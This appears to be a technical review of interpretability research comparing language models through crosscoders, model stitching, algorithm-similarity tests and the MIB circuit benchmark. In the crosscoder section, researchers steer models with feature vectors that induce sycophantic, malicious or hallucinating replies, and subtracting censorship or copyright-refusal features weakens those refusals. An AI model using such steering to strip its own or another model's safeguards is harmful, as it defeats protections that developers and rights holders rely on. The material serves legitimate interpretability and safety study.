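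4. Each model also has its own decoder, which holds one vector per feature. The crosscoder rebuilds the two activations as

$$\hat x^A=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

5. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce the total squared error of both reconstructions.

Each feature is therefore a pair of directions, $d_i^A$ in one model and $d_i^B$ in the other, which share a single value. The directions don't have to resemble each other, so it doesn't matter that the models use different coordinates.

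If a feature only helps to rebuild model A, its vector in model B should shrink towards zero. Researchers check this with the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to A, a value near 0 means it belongs to B, and a value of 0.5 means A and B share it equally.

Training favours shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models represent might reduce A's and B's errors by 1 each, for a total of 2. An equally prominent concept that only A represents would reduce the total by 1, so training would add the shared concept. Even the features that training assigns mainly to one model are rarely exclusive to it. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about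 an eighth as long as the Llama one.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken propose a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training starts. Of its 131,072 features, 5 per cent can only encode and rebuild model A, 5 per cent can only encode and rebuild model B, and the other 90 per cent serve both. If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three sets, the training error becomes

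$$\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

plus a small term that revives features which have stopped activating. A place reserved for A now earns 1 from either concept in the example above, so the shared concept has lost its advantage. But it hasn't become a worse choice either. If the shared set has missed a concept that both models represent, that concept can fill a place reserved for A and look exclusive.

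Both effects appeared in a test on artificial data, where the concepts exclusive to each model were known. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 random directions, each representing a concept. They made about 51 concepts exclusive to model A and another 51 exclusive to model B, and passed B's concepts through a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to imitate a separately trained model. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to features reserved for one model, and others matched no concept at all.

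Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. The artificial data suits the method, though, because every concept is a straight direction and one affine map relates the two models almost perfectly. The test therefore doesn't show how well the DFC works when real models depart from these conditions.

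### What the dictionaries found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. For each comparison, they collected 100 million pairs of activations from around the middle of the models, half from web text and half from chats.

The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match up token positions. One tokeniser might keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". Their program compares the current token from each model. If their text differs, it adds tokens to the shorter side until both sides spell the same string. It then takes the activation at the last token on each side, because attention lets that position use information from earlier tokens. The program aligned more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test texts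 for both pairs of models. Most failures were chats containing emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters.

Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared part of the dictionary could be used to translate directions from Llama to Qwen. They took directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour that another method had found in Llama. For each direction, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the matching Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user, write malicious replies or invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the translation did not depend on a feature that already closely matched one of them. The evidence consists of sample replies rather than a success rate.

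The researchers tested some striking features in the reserved sets by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses |
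| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce protected texts, mostly inventing them |

Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers to 30 prompts for each of the Qwen and Llama features. Each feature strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect in the other model.

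The copyright feature best shows the method's value. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they didn't know about the copyright difference in advance, and nobody had to write a test for it. Finding it still took a good deal of filtering. A language model labelled the features and flagged labels that sounded concerning, and the researchers then kept the flagged features that had a clear effect when steered. They report that most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the DFC as a first screen.

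The findings also varied between training runs, as they do with ordinary SAEs. Across five runs with different random seeds or reserved-set sizes, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times. Narrower features, on topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three runs. Failing to find a Taiwan feature with a single DFC is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

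### Exclusive features and absent concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Communist Party's positions and that no direction in Llama is its linear counterpart. They don't claim that Llama is unaware of those positions. Even the first claim needs separate evidence, because a DFC sets the other model's vector to zero by design. This guarantees a relative norm of exactly 1, which would be strong evidence if it came from a standard crosscoder.

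They therefore trained an affine map between the two models' activations, without using the dictionary, and converted each feature's vector with this map. They steered one model with the original vector and the other with the converted one, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. More of the DFC's reserved features scored 5 for exclusivity than of a standard crosscoder's most one-sided features. All the features in the table above scored 5.

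A score of 5 may also mean that the map failed. In one published example, steering Llama with its feature for floating islands made it describe a floating island resort, but steering Qwen with the converted vector made it repeat phrases about "the user". It would be very surprising if Qwen had no representation of islands. The affine map may be inaccurate for such a rare direction, or Qwen may represent "floating" and "island" separately, with no single direction for both.

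A feature in a reserved set could reflect a concept that the other model lacks, one that it encodes differently, or one that the shared set missed. A probe trained on the other model's activations for the same texts would help to separate these cases. If the probe could detect the concept, the information is present in the other model, and "exclusive" describes only how the first model encodes it.

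### Moving activations through a learned map

In model stitching, a researcher runs the first layers of one model, converts the activations with a learned map, and feeds them into the later layers of another model. A similarity score can be high even if it ignores a low-variance direction that those later layers depend on. A stitched model that loses such a direction will make mistakes, so good performance is stronger evidence than a high similarity score that the second model can use the converted activations.

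In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched together two models with quite different architectures, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent network RWKV, which reads text in sequence and summarises it in a fixed-size state. Both models stayed frozen while an adapter was trained to map between them. The adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model. It learned to reconstruct each model's activations from a common space and to place the two models' activations for the same token close together in that space. It was not trained to predict the next token or answer questions.

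The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice science questions that the stitched models got right. Random guessing would score about 25%. The affine columns show results for a simpler map, fitted separately at each connection point.

| Model | ARC-Easy, adapter | ARC-Easy, affine map | SciQ, adapter | SciQ, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 RWKV | 62.2 | 60.2 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
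| 17 Pythia layers, then 15 RWKV | 57.5 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| 25 Pythia layers, then 7 RWKV | 59.6 | 59.2 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 Pythia | 59.6 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 47.5 |
| 17 RWKV layers, then 15 Pythia | 48.6 | 34.8 | 54.5 | 35.9 |
| 25 RWKV layers, then 7 Pythia | 47.0 | 39.4 | 51.1 | 42.7 |

On their own, RWKV scored 61.8 and 67.0 on the two tests and Pythia scored 65.3 and 81.0. The top row is a fairly easy case, although it looks the most impressive, because RWKV does most of the processing and Pythia's representations after five layers may still be close to the input text. In the third row, Pythia may have nearly completed the computation before the handover, since reading an answer directly from Pythia after 25 layers gave about the same accuracy as adding the seven RWKV layers.

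The experiment that passed Pythia's activations to RWKV after 17 layers is more informative. The stitched model beat a baseline that applied Pythia's output layer directly to those activations by 17 percentage points on ARC-Easy and 18 on SciQ, which suggests that RWKV's later layers made use of Pythia's intermediate activations. The baseline is weak, though, because Pythia's output layer wasn't trained on activations from the middle of the model.

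Kotama and colleagues chose favourable conditions, since the two models share a tokeniser, width, depth and pretraining text. The adapter worked much less well on text unlike its own training data. With five Pythia layers followed by RWKV, perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts text better) was 3.9 on instructions like those in the adapter's training data, between the scores of the two original models. On Wikipedia articles it was 45, compared with 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia.

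Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried less closely matched models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Google, training a small network to convert one model's activation for a question into the other's. The first test measured how often the converted activation was closest to the right question among 20 candidates. For the second test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the converted activation into the receiving model at the end of the prompt "Answer:", let the model write 25 tokens, and checked which of the 20 questions the text was closest to. A control repeated the second test with the activation for a different question. Chance was 5 per cent throughout.

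| Transfer | Correct match | Match after insertion | Match with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

FLAN-T5's encoder reads text in both directions while the other three models read only forwards, which might explain why the conversion failed. CKA at the middle layers gave some indication of this failure. It was about 0.01 between FLAN-T5 and Qwen2 and at most 0.11 between FLAN-T5 and the other two, compared with 0.16 to 0.42 among the three forward-reading models. But untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a CKA of about 0.8, and Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large activations distort the score in trained models. Neighbour overlap ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 for pairs with FLAN-T5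 and from 0.19 to 0.43 for pairs without it, so it did not separate the two groups. The three remaining transfers did about equally well on the first test, so it didn't predict which of them would change what the receiving model wrote.

The single success was modest, at seven of 30 trials (23.3 per cent), with ten questions tried three times each. It only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The generated text was usually related to the question but did not answer it. For example, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. AI agents ran the experiments, analysed the data and drafted the paper under the direction of its one human author, which is another reason to wait for a replication. However, Cárdenas Piepereit fixed the criterion for success in advance and released the data.

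The failures with Mistral may have come from using the wrong layer or from compressing the model to 4-bit weights, so they don't prove that its representations are incompatible with the others. Stitching can show that a usable translation exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out.

### When the map does the work

A map can also succeed when the two models represent the input in entirely different ways. Given enough parameters, it could identify the input from one model's activation and then output an activation that makes the other model produce the right answer.

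Kotama and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Smith and colleagues stitched together networks trained on different tasks, and even networks for images and for birdsong. Stitching also worked with random clusters of points that came from no network. Another 2025 study, by Balogh and Jelasity, traced part of the problem of misleading stitching results to maps trained on the final task. Such a map can learn to produce activations that the receiving model would never compute itself but that still lead to the right output.

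The NinaXander adapter avoids that problem because its training never involved the task. Kotama and colleagues also shuffled the pairing of tokens between the models, and the adapter's predictions became worse than guessing the average activation. But their main defence is the affine map, which is far less flexible than the adapter and still predicted 49 to 54 per cent of the variance in the other model's activations, compared with 56 to 58 per cent for the adapter on the same data.

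The accuracy figures support this defence in only one direction. From Pythia to RWKV, the affine map did about as well as the adapter, so much of what RWKV needs seems to be available in Pythia through a simple transformation. From RWKV to Pythia, the affine map lost between 8 and 23 points. The adapter's extra flexibility may partly explain its results in this direction, although the two maps also differed in their training data and objectives. Smith and colleagues obtained misleading matches with simple maps too, so using a simple map reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fits a rotation on some words and tests it on others, which makes it less likely that the map itself creates the match.

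Predicting activations accurately isn't sufficient either. Kotama and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Xin in which a linear map between small Pythia models captured 88 per cent of the variance. When the researchers replaced the receiving model's activations with the converted ones, the model did worse on questions requiring several steps of reasoning, possibly because the missing 12 per cent included something essential.

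### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Two models could have matching features and still combine them differently. Checking this usually means working out each model's algorithm for a task and comparing the two, which takes a great deal of effort. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm.

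A network could decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, ..., 10, or by looking for duplicates. Sun and Toneva call a description of such a procedure an interpretation, and they call any network that fits the description an implementation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

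Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some:

1. It makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
2. It draws two variants of model 1 and one of model 2 and measures how well a linear map can turn one variant's representations into another's. It records a 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of model 2, and otherwise a 0.
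3. It does the same with the models' roles swapped, repeats both comparisons $n$ times, and adds up the results to get $s$.
4. The score is $1-|s/n-1|$.

If the two models' variants are interchangeable, each comparison is equally likely to give 0 or 1, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own sibling, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. However, the formula can also make models appear equivalent when they are easy to tell apart. For example, if model 1's variants form a tight cluster and model 2's are scattered widely around it, the first comparison could always give 1 and the second always 0, so $s/n$ would again be 1.

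Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on the number-list task. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 small transformers for each one. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network scored 0.01. This is good evidence that Congruity reflects the networks' algorithms, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used and the networks for a single algorithm had different architectures.

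Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average across families was 0.13. If the small and large Pythia models use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to the large one. But models in a family also share training data and many design choices, which could produce the same pattern of scores. Sun and Toneva also could not fully explain why some pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored unexpectedly high.

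A third experiment compared part-of-speech labelling with next-token prediction within GPT-2. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, whose position depends largely on grammar, and about 0.48 for articles and prepositions. This fits what Sun and Toneva expected, but the difference was moderate and they chose the token groups by intuition.

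They also prove that representation similarity limits how different two interpretations can be. Put together, their two bounds are

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{interp}}\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{repr}}+\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{interp}}$ is the distance between the interpretations, and $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ is the error in converting each model's representations into the other's with linear maps. $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the difference between the two models' outputs. Each $\delta$ is the error in converting between one model's representations and its output with linear maps, and each $\kappa$ is the spread of an interpretation's implementations. $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the representations, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ measures how strongly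 a small change in the first model's circuit can affect its representations.

The left side means that sufficiently different representations rule out a shared algorithm. The right side means that similar representations imply similar algorithms, but only if the other terms are small. A vague interpretation such as "outputs the correct name" fits very many different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and the bound is almost uninformative. The $\delta$ terms are also hard to keep small, because every layer must be close to a linear function of the output. That seems unlikely for the early layers of a language model, which mostly encode the current words.

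Congruity also depends on interpretation, because researchers have to know which components are irrelevant to the task before they can make variants. Sun and Toneva could rely on circuits that others had already found for the Mary-and-John task, but studying a new behaviour would first require locating its circuit in both models.

### The need for both models' activations

All of these methods need activations from both models on the same text, and steering and stitching also require changing a model's activations while it runs. The four studies used only open-weight models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Cárdenas Piepereit reports having no access to the internals of frontier models and leaves open whether the findings apply to those models.

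Access to activations is a bigger obstacle than computing cost at this scale. For each comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about a day collecting activations on three graphics processors and another day training the crosscoder on one. Two companies could compute CKA by exchanging matrices of inner products, but a crosscoder trains on the activations themselves, and few companies are likely to give a rival 100 million of those.

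A developer could instead compare its closed model with an open-weight one on its own computers. If several developers used the same open-weight model, they would have a common point of reference. They would still have to agree on the text, layers and training settings. Outsiders could not check the results without access to the closed models.

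## Benchmarks for locating the parts of a model that do a task

Sun and Toneva could compare how GPT-2 and Pythia complete the Mary-and-John sentence only because other researchers had already found the circuits involved. Different methods for finding circuits can give different results for the same model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, ranks these methods by intervening on the parts of the model they pick out.

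MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method has to find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the causal variable localisation track, it has to find where an activation holds one particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. The tasks are:

- completing the Mary-and-John sentence with the right name
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
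- answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, when the prompt has already stated the colour
- answering school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy set and a harder one

The causal variable track also uses RAVEL, a dataset about cities.

Four of the five models are ordinary open-weight language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The fifth was trained to contain a known circuit. MIB pairs an ordinary model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. Researchers can download the training data and a public test set, but they have to upload their results to the leaderboard to get a score on the private test set. For the name task, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

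### From a prompt to a faithfulness score

For the name task, testing a proposed circuit works like this:

1. The original prompt has John giving an apple to somebody, and the right continuation is "Mary".
2. MIB pairs this prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. In one possible version Mary gives the apple away, so the right continuation is "John".
3. The evaluator runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves its activations.
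4. The evaluator runs the original prompt again, but replaces the output of everything outside the proposed circuit with the saved values.
5. The result is the margin $m$, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the replacements should make little difference. Faithfulness expresses the margin relative to two reference points:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

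Here $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which counterfactual values replace everything. Suppose the margin is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then $(3.3-0.5)/(4.0-0.5)=2.8/3.5=0.8$.

The faithfulness score depends on the replacement values. If the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names, the empty circuit computes the answer to that prompt, so its margin should be negative. If that margin were −4.0 and the other two were unchanged, the faithfulness would be 0.91. Researchers sometimes use average activations as replacements instead, which would change the score again. Two papers' scores are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same replacements, which is why MIB fixes the replacement values.

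### One score for many circuit sizes

Larger circuits are easier to make faithful, and the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. MIB therefore tests circuits of nine sizes, which keep between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the model's connections. To compare methods that select neurons, components or connections, MIB measures the size of every circuit in connections. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and part of a component counts as the corresponding share of them. For example, a quarter of the neurons in a component with 40 outgoing connections would count as ten.

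Two metrics summarise the curve of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The table gives the faithfulness of two hypothetical methods in four size ranges of equal width.

| Method | Smallest | Small | Large | Largest | CPR | CMD |
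|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

B's circuits favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that favour the wrong one. B therefore scores better on CPR, and A on CMD. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help with the task, while CMD is more relevant to explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

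Both metrics give little weight to very small circuits, which are the ones a person has the best chance of understanding. Randomly chosen circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 in the ordinary models. That is the value to expect if their faithfulness stays at 0 until they include half of the connections and then rises steadily to 1 (0.5 for the lower half of the range plus 0.25 for the upper half). On such a scale, circuits with under 1 per cent of the connections could fail completely and add only about 0.01 to the CMD.

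### Which methods find good circuits

The obvious way to find a circuit is to patch every connection in turn, but this requires a separate run for each one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the gradient shows how the margin responds to a small change in $v$'s input. The estimate assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one, which is often wrong. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) tries to correct this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. One version interpolates between the inputs and another between the activations.

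Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved on plain attribution patching, and that circuits made of individual connections did better than those made of whole components. A method that learns which connections to keep also performed well.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports later results on the private test set, including entries from three teams in the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that EAP-IG could give the same connection a positive score (meaning it helps) on one sample of a task's data and a negative score (meaning it hurts) on another. They resampled the training data many times and dropped the connections whose scores kept changing sign. They also controlled how many positive connections the circuit included. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods.

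Each cell in this table gives the CMD followed by the CPR.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.45 / 1.22 | not submitted |
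| Mondorf and colleagues, hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | not submitted | not submitted |

Nearly every method does well on the name task, which researchers have studied for years. The methods differ more on less familiar tasks, where the newer ones aren't always better. Plain EAP has a lower CMD than both EAP-IG versions on the two Llama tasks in the table. On Llama's colour questions, the method of Nikankin and colleagues has by far the worst CMD of those tested but a better CPR than any EAP variant.

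The rankings also changed across models and tasks. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the name task, their method's CMD was an excellent 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, not far below the random score of 0.72. A method that selects whole components had a CPR of only 0.42 on the name task in Llama, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG on inputs. But on colour questions in Llama, the component method had the highest CPR, at 1.87.

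The same method can also produce different circuits, because researchers can use different rules to select connections from its scores. For example, they can keep the connections with the most positive scores or those with the largest scores of either sign. On the names task in Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG on inputs has a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 1.63. A CMD of 0.02 means the curve stays within 0.02 of 1 on average, so the area under it, which is the CPR, would have to be between 0.98 and 1.02. The two scores must therefore come from different series of circuits.

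The shared task's organisers concluded that there was no clear winner. They didn't compare running times, and the many missing entries make an overall ranking impossible.

### Finding one variable inside an activation

The causal variable track starts with an algorithm that the model might be using. For adding two-digit numbers, the algorithm could have a variable for the carry. For example, the original problem might be 13 + 25, which has no carry, and the counterfactual problem 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1. If the carry from the second problem replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm should answer 48. This is the wrong answer to both problems (38 and 42), so if the language model also answers 48 after the same replacement in its internal representations, that is good evidence that the intervention changed the carry and nothing else.

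Researchers call this an interchange intervention. To do the same thing in the language model, they need to know which part of the activation holds the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by learning a rotation $Q$. It rotates the activations for both problems, copies $k$ coordinates from the counterfactual one into the original one, and rotates the result back:

$$h^*=Q^\top\big(PQ\,h_{\mathrm{counterfactual}}+(I-P)\,Q\,h_{\mathrm{original}}\big)$$

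The matrix $P$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The model finishes its computation from $h^*$. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the score is the percentage of test examples on which they match.

The toy activations for "cat" (4, 0) and "car" (0, 4) show why the rotation helps. Copying the first coordinate of "car" into "cat" gives (0, 0), which is not the activation for either word. After a rotation by 45 degrees, "cat" is (2.83, 2.83) and "car" is (−2.83, 2.83), so copying the first coordinate turns "cat" into "car". This works because the two activations differ along a single direction that involves both neurons, and the rotation lines up that direction with the first coordinate.

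RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing others. Suppose the original prompt is about Paris and the counterfactual prompt is about Tokyo. If a researcher replaces the continent features from the Paris prompt with those from the Tokyo prompt, the model should place Paris in Asia but still in France. Replacing the whole activation would change both the continent and the country.

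The table shows the percentage of matches, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactuals, with the best layer in brackets. For plain neurons, principal components and SAE features, the researchers learn a mask that selects which ones to exchange. (Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most.)

| Method | Continent, Gemma-2 | Continent, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
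|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 75 (83) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Plain neurons | 66 (71) | 68 (80) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 62 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 53 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average for all three RAVEL variables in both models, and for the colour questions in all three models tested. But for the carry in Gemma-2, no method did much better than exchanging the whole activation. Gemma-2 may add numbers without using a separate carry, or it may use one that none of the methods can find, and the score would be low either way.

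SAE features did no better than plain neurons, though Mueller and colleagues report one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2. The advantage there is only one percentage point at the best layer, and the average is lower. SAE results also ranged from close to the best method to close to the worst. This is disappointing for a technique meant to find more meaningful units than neurons. But DAS learns from labelled examples of the variable it is meant to find, while an SAE learns its dictionary without labels. MIB therefore doesn't test the main reason to use an SAE, which is to find concepts that nobody has specified beforehand. SAEBench, a separate benchmark, covers more of the uses of SAEs.

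A method's high score at its best layer can be misleading, because the activation at some layers may contain little besides the answer, so the method doesn't need to isolate anything. On the colour questions, exchanging the whole activation scored 100 per cent at the best layer in Gemma-2 and Llama, but the averages were 61 and 77 per cent.

Only one team entered this track of the shared task. Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to DAS during training. In Llama, the simpler of their two versions raised the average score from 75 to 84 per cent for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country, and from 63 to 72 for the language. It did not change the score for the carry. On the colour questions, their methods gained between zero and four points, which could be noise because the test set has only 50 questions.

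### Models with a known circuit

To check whether a method has found the right connections, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Lindner and colleagues released Tracr for this purpose in 2023. It compiles a program, written in a small language called RASP, directly into the weights of a transformer, so the program fully explains the model. However, compiled weights are mostly zeros, and each variable gets its own set of coordinates, so a method could succeed on compiled models and fail on ordinary ones.

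The small transformers in InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) have known circuits but learn by gradient descent, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models. Training uses interchange interventions to make chosen components hold chosen variables, and penalises any effect the remaining components have on the output. MIB's fifth model is an InterpBench model with a circuit for the name task.

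A method's score on this model is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing should give about 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists these results beside the CMD for ordinary models:

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | CMD, names, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
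| EAP, counterfactual replacements | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

EAP with average replacements was much worse than the other methods at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour but second best at recovering the known circuit. EAP-IG on inputs, one of the strongest methods on ordinary models, was the weakest of the four at recovering the circuit. Either faithfulness is a poor measure of whether a method finds the true connections, or results on the artificial model don't reliably predict how methods perform on GPT-2. One small model isn't enough to tell which, and the differences between the scores, which range from 0.71 to 0.81, are not large.

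The model's circuit is certain, but the model is small and does one narrow task, and its training discourages the redundant and overlapping computations that make ordinary models hard to explain. Nobody knows how to build a known circuit into a large general-purpose model without changing the properties that researchers want to study.

### Many explanations for one network

An ordinary network might not have a single correct circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

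In one study, researchers deleted different parts of a neural network that computed XOR and found 85 circuits that still computed it perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as DAS does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These give the same output but use different intermediate steps. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm.

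As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they share all but one connection. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so matching its outputs is a weak test. MIB's test is more demanding because it measures the size of the model's preference as well as its answer, over hundreds of prompts for most tasks. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, up to about four gates, and language models learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues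 acknowledge that large models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear needs to show why.

They discuss several responses:

- Accept that there are many explanations. If the aim is to predict or control a behaviour, any circuit that does so on new inputs may be good enough.
- Prefer the simplest explanation. In their experiments this did not leave a single candidate, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different account.
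- Require more of an explanation. It could have to account for the whole network, including evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect.
- Combine several kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues likewise propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating an interpretation.

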